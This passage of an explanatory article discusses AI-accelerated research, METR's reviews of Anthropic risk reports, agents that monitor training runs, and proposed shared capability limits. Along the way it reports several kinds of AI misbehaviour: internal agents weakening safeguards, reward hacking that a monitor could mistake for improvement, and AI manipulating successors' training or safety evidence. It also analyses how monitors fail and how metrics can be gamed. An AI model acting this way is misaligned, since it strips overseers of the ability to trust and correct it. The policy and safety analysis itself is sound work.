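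METR and Anthropic disagreed only about whether to call the acceleration from AI "less than two" or "roughly two". Brinsa adds that in the private version of the report, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Such estimates are so uncertain that Anthropic could not be sure whether it had crossed the threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra concluded from METR's findings for October that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

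Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic "concludes" has crossed the threshold, so the company decides whether its own obligation applies. METR reviewed the August report anyway, but a less cooperative company could avoid scrutiny by settling on a figure of 1.9 instead of 2.

An earlier review found weaker evidence for a more confident claim. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but judged the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between the two reports,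 according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

### What happens when no person is watching

Researchers give monitoring to agents so that they don't have to watch the run themselves. As agents' unaided success rate rises, researchers have less reason to look at a run before it ends. This hardly matters when a machine stalls, because an agent can replace the machine and the researcher can read about it later. It matters much more if the model being trained has begun to misbehave. Reward hacking, for example, raises the reward, so a careless monitor could report it as an improvement.

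Suppose that a person and an agent would each notice 80% of such cases, and that they miss different ones at random. If both watch, they miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

of the cases. If the person only reads the agent's report, they miss 20%. An unaided success rate can rise while this happens, because it measures how often people stay out of the task, and not how much misbehavior gets past the monitor.

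A monitoring agent could also be a safety risk itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal agents had weakened safeguards. Anthropic's policy discusses the risk that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. An agent that monitors training runs is well placed to do both. Even an honest agent may overlook what a closely related model is doing if both learned from similar data and have the same blind spots.

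Going back to human monitoring isn't realistic, however. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks in which its models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. One person spending five minutes on each of 3,000 environments would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and the model's behavior could change the next day. Agents can look at far more of a run than people can. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems.

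A more practical safeguard is for people to keep checking the monitors. They could read a random sample of runs that look healthy, plant misbehavior to see whether the agent reports it, and use a different model as a second monitor. In its risk report, Anthropic distinguishes between asynchronous monitoring, which examines actions afterward, and interventions that block actions before they happen. Reading a log the next morning is enough for a fault that only wastes computing time, but may be too late if an agent has disabled a safeguard. Such checks can use a lot of compute. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

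So far, much of the reassurance about AI risk has come from the models' limited capabilities. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly for this reason, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That argument weakens as agents improve, even if their alignment stays the same.

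### Publishing indicators and agreeing on limits

OpenAI makes a democratic argument for companies to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In September it wrote that disclosing risks, incidents and safeguards is necessary but not enough, because people also need to understand how the most capable systems are developing and how they are speeding up research inside the companies. It added that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. People outside the companies cannot take part in deciding whether to pursue it if only the companies know how fast they are moving.

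Anthropic has made three such measures public: its capabilities index, its estimate of how much of its research is AI-led and, since 4 December, its pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, says the loss data includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its index score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Without these figures, outsiders would have had to wait for a release to learn about this progress.

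Pachocki wants companies to do more than disclose. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a proposal in which companies would each adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the reason for shared rules: a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said what the limit would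 be or how a company would pass.

A passing standard would need a lot of testing. If a company wanted 95% confidence that its monitors miss fewer than 5% of serious cases, they would have to catch all of 59 planted cases in a row, since a monitor that misses 5% would manage this with a probability of

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

To show a miss rate below 1%, they would have to catch 299 planted cases in a row. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than a capable model's attempts to avoid notice.

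Loss has some advantages as the basis for a limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could tell when it was approaching a limit. A limit based on training compute can miss better methods, though it might seem simpler. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, and often far fewer. A limit at that level would not have stopped most of them, including some that advanced the frontier.

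Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index (137 to 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Limiting only pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic's flawed environments show one way that training can go wrong. Lorica mentions another drawback from Anthropic's reply, which is that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and then advance faster once they were allowed to cross it.

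The companies would also need a common test. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on their own data in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. An outside body could keep a set of unpublished text and test every company's models on it, correcting for their different tokenizers.

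Even then, companies could game the test. Kaplan warns that they could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Success rates are just as easy to manipulate, and a rule based on them would give companies that now benefit from reporting capable agents a reason to make them look worse. Suppose a rule applied once agents completed 50% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and a company's true rate was 55%. If researchers sent an unnecessary correction in one of every ten successful sessions, the reported rate would fall to 49.5%, just below the threshold.

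Kaplan would use several measures together. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Kaplan calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and wants to collaborate on shared measures. He is more positive than Faisal's headline, which has Anthropic saying that OpenAI's limit "won't work".

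Using several measures makes the rule harder to game, since a change that worsens the loss would not necessarily lower the capability score. But it also makes the rule harder to apply, because if the loss is above the limit but the capability score is too high, someone has to decide which measure counts, preferably before any company is in that position.

Confidentiality is a more difficult objection, because the figures that best explain a company's progress may also help its competitors. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason. A competitor couldn't learn how to build a better agent from a 25% success rate on serving code, but it could learn much more from details of which training methods worked.

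Outside assessors can examine such details without publishing them. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This arrangement protects secrets, but the public has to rely on the assessors' judgment, as readers of METR's redacted report already did. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Lawmakers could then check METR's conclusions themselves, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

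Critics could also call the proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic know how their models score on every measure they suggest, so they could favor a limit that hinders a competitor more than themselves. They could also favor testing requirements that only large companies can afford. One reply is that a limit on capability affects the leading companies first, since a smaller developer might not reach it for years. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety, and that they avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller ones. Requiring only the largest developers to publish indicators would carry less risk of capture than a limit, because it would not stop anyone from training a model.
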